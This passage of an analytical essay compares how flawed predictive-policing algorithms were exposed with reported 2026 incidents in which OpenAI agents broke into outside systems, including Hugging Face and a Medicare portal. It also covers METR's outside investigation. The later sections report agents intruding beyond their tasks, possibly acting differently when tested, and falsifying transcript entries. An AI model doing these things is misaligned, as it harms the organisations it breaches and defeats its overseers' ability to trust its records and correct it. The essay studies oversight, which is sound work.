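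Owners chose to end most of the abandoned systems, and few explained why. Press coverage sometimes worked quickly. Oregon's human services department decided to drop a tool for screening child-welfare calls two weeks after an Associated Press story, four years into the project. Court cases took much longer. Lawyers for people in Idaho whose home-care benefits an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours on the case and more than $40,000 on experts.

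The study includes 16 systems that survived, which makes it a better comparison than a list of closures. But critics had attacked those systems too, so the study cannot show what happens to a harmful algorithm that nobody criticises. Johnson and colleagues also chose cases with plenty of public documentation, and counted a product as abandoned if at least one customer had dropped it. Their claim that publicity made a response "significantly more likely" describes a pattern in their cases, not the result of a statistical test.

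Their search ended in 2023, so neither study covers the end of the Gangs Matrix or CAS.

### What the missing cases could hide

All of these samples leave out failures that nobody has found, which makes detection look faster than it is. Suppose 100 police programs start in the same year, all of them fail, and each year outsiders detect a tenth of the failures still hidden. After eight years they will have found 57. A researcher who studied those 57 would report that the median failure was found in the fourth year, but outsiders would need until the seventh year to find half of all 100. The true median for police programs is therefore probably longer than five and a half years.

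Because of the missing cases, the table may also understate how often the police catch failures themselves. Journalists publish what they find, but a police force that notices its own mistake may switch the system off without announcing it. The public learned that Kent had dropped PredPol only because a newspaper reported it months later.

The event just before a closure is also not necessarily its cause. Several pressures on LASER had built up by the time Los Angeles closed it. PredPol is a partial comparison. It faced the same campaign, auditor and commissioners but stayed in use for another year, so that kind of pressure was not enough to close a program the police chief still wanted.

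Los Angeles dropped PredPol when money was short, so a closure doesn't prove that a system predicted badly. Some systems, such as the Dutch tool Preselect Recidive, remained in use despite evidence against them.

To compare kinds of oversight properly, researchers would need a list that included every program from the day police adopted it, even those nobody has criticised. They would follow all the programs for the same number of years, record from the start who had access to what, and test each program's predictions in the same way. A public register would provide the list, and Redden and her colleagues recommend one for all levels of government.

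Random audits would show how much other kinds of oversight miss. Suppose auditors choose 20 of 100 programs at random and find serious failures in 8, of which journalists have already exposed 2. That would suggest that about 40 of the 100 programs have serious failures and that journalists have exposed roughly a quarter of those. The estimate would be imprecise because the sample is small, but nobody can make even a rough estimate for predictive policing today.

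### How three AI incidents came to light

The same questions apply to AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. In 2026, agents run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into or took over other organisations' systems several times. Three cases show how these incidents became public.

The best-known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July, according to Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026). Scientific American reported that Hugging Face noticed the attack with help from its own AI and published a post about it before OpenAI admitted responsibility. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI did not learn what its agents had done until a week afterwards, by which time Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

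OpenAI had missed earlier chances to find the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which drew on the company's own investigation. An outage on 4 July prompted a security inquiry, but OpenAI let its experiments restart on 7 July, four days before the intrusion.

In a second case, OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and the company confirmed this only after Reuters revealed it (Nolan, 2026). Some employees had known for weeks, so the delay was in telling the public.

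The third case has the clearest dates, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it. An agent breached a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 19 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed what happened next:

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 12 August | OpenAI has documented the breach by this date, after a review of past runs | 54 |
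| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and other security bodies have learned of it | 92 |

More than half of the delay came before OpenAI documented the breach, and another 29 days passed before it told anyone in the Australian government. The company then wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, where the message sat unread for almost 36 hours. Government procedures took up most of the remaining nine days. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

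Like the drivers who never learned that the Border Patrol had flagged them, Services Australia did not know anything had happened. It might never have found out without OpenAI's email. Victims therefore may not notice what has happened to them, even when the victim is an organisation with a security team.

### What access did outside investigators get?

After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, about six weeks after the intrusion. None of the outside evaluations of police programs in the table was nearly as fast.

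According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already said that a thorough investigation would need to let investigators read complete transcripts, interview staff, run the models involved and search the training data.

METR received much of the first two. It reviewed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI initially supplied only about 285 transcripts, then provided a much fuller set after METR pointed out the gaps.

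METR could not run the main model, which OpenAI said was unavailable even to its own researchers, and questions about training were out of scope. METR's staff could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly.

METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions and a period from 26 June to 13 July. This scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

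The agreed scope of a review can matter more than the amount of data available to it. The federal reviewers in Pasco County had full access but examined the wrong lists. METR studied the relevant incident but did not assess whether OpenAI should have prevented it or noticed it sooner.

METR also depended on OpenAI's goodwill. It took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models for the analysis, worth roughly $400,000. Its researchers admitted that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stood by their conclusions. An inspector general doesn't face that problem in the same way, because police departments can't choose whether to invite one. Alabama's attorney general began a more compulsory inquiry that same week by sending OpenAI a subpoena, Axios reported.

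### What carries over to newer AI systems?

The delays in these incidents were days or months, compared with years in policing, partly because the failures were easier to recognise. Investigators can recognise a break-in as soon as they see it, but finding that Chicago's list did not reduce shootings required following hundreds of people for a year. If newer AI systems fail gradually too, for instance by giving slightly worse advice to one group of people, detection could again take years.

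A fixed scoring formula is also easier to test than an AI agent. Chicago's formula would give the same person the same score whether an officer or an auditor ran it. An AI agent takes in information about its surroundings, so it may behave differently if it can tell that someone is testing it. Good test results are then weaker evidence of how the agent behaves in ordinary use, and investigators have more reason to look at records of its real work.

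AI agents usually leave much better records than the police did, including their own step-by-step reasoning, but those records help only if someone reads them in time. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he did not understand why AI companies did not routinely analyse such logs, according to another article in Fortune (2026).

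Reading the logs takes so much work that METR had to hand much of its analysis to other AI agents. These agents made mistakes that METR's staff did not notice for some time, including missing a large amount of data. METR also estimated that about 7% of the transcripts contained entries falsified by the agents under study, though all the examples it found were small and easy to spot. Police records also had many errors, but a points formula could not alter the records.

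Speed is probably the most important difference. When Los Angeles's inspector general reported on LASER, the program was still running, so a late audit could still prevent some of the harm. The Hugging Face intrusion was over in about three days, so even METR's unusually quick investigation could only help prevent future intrusions.

For fast incidents, outside audits therefore cannot replace the company's own monitoring of its agents as they work. Someone outside the company still has to check that this monitoring happens, because employees knew about the German wiki incident and the public did not. A deadline for telling victims would also help. It could have removed most of the 29 days that followed OpenAI's documentation of the Medicare breach, though it would not have shortened the 54 days before it.

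Outside evaluators work faster when they have agreed access before anything goes wrong, as in Baden-Württemberg. METR and OpenAI, by contrast, reached their agreement on 29 July, more than two weeks after the intrusion ended. Testing is most likely to stop a system when it happens before anyone relies on the system, as in the West Midlands. Similarly, a company can delay an unreleased AI model more easily than it can withdraw one that customers depend on.
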